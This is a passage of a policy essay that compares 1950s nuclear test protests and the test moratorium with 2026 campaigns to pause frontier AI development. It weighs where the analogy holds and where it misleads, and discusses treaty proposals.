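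On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Street protest has contributed little to any of this. A march on AI companies in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer, and PauseAI's largest protest was not much bigger. Thousands joined the first Aldermaston march. Large crowds protested in the 1950s while officials insisted that nuclear tests were safe, whereas the AI protests of 2026 are small even though some of the people building AI are warning about it themselves.

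### Does the comparison mislead?

The main objection to the comparison is that nobody in 1955 doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do. The Bravo test had taken place, and Hiroshima had shown what a much smaller bomb did to a city. People agreed that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe and argued about whether deterrence would prevent one. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is in dispute, and the analysts ABC News interviewed disagreed about how likely it was, so campaigners against AI have to establish the danger before they can argue about the remedy.

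Speed is another problem. Nine years passed between Nehru's call for a standstill and the signing of a partial ban. AI models change so much in a year that a treaty that took as long might regulate systems nobody was building any longer.

The comparison can also make restraint look harder than it is. Getting ahead in nuclear weapons made a government feel safer, but winning a race to uncontrollable AI would put it in danger from its own system. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that self-interest could push leaders towards a moratorium as they come to expect greater harm from losing control. This depends on leaders believing in the danger, and Trump's remark suggests he worries more about losing the race.

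The nuclear case still helps with problems that do not depend on the technology. David Meyer found that campaigns against nuclear weapons grew when experts close to government disagreed, and AI companies now have similar disputes. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at what he considered reckless risks, and a senior safety researcher there put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10 per cent, according to ABC News. If the pattern holds, the small crowds at AI protests in 2026 may grow.

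The test moratorium is a more useful precedent than the treaty for anyone who thinks time is short. The three nuclear powers arranged it within months, without a treaty or inspectors, but they never agreed on what would justify resuming tests. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes asking American and Chinese experts which risks worry them and how to address each one, as a first step towards agreeing when development could safely resume.
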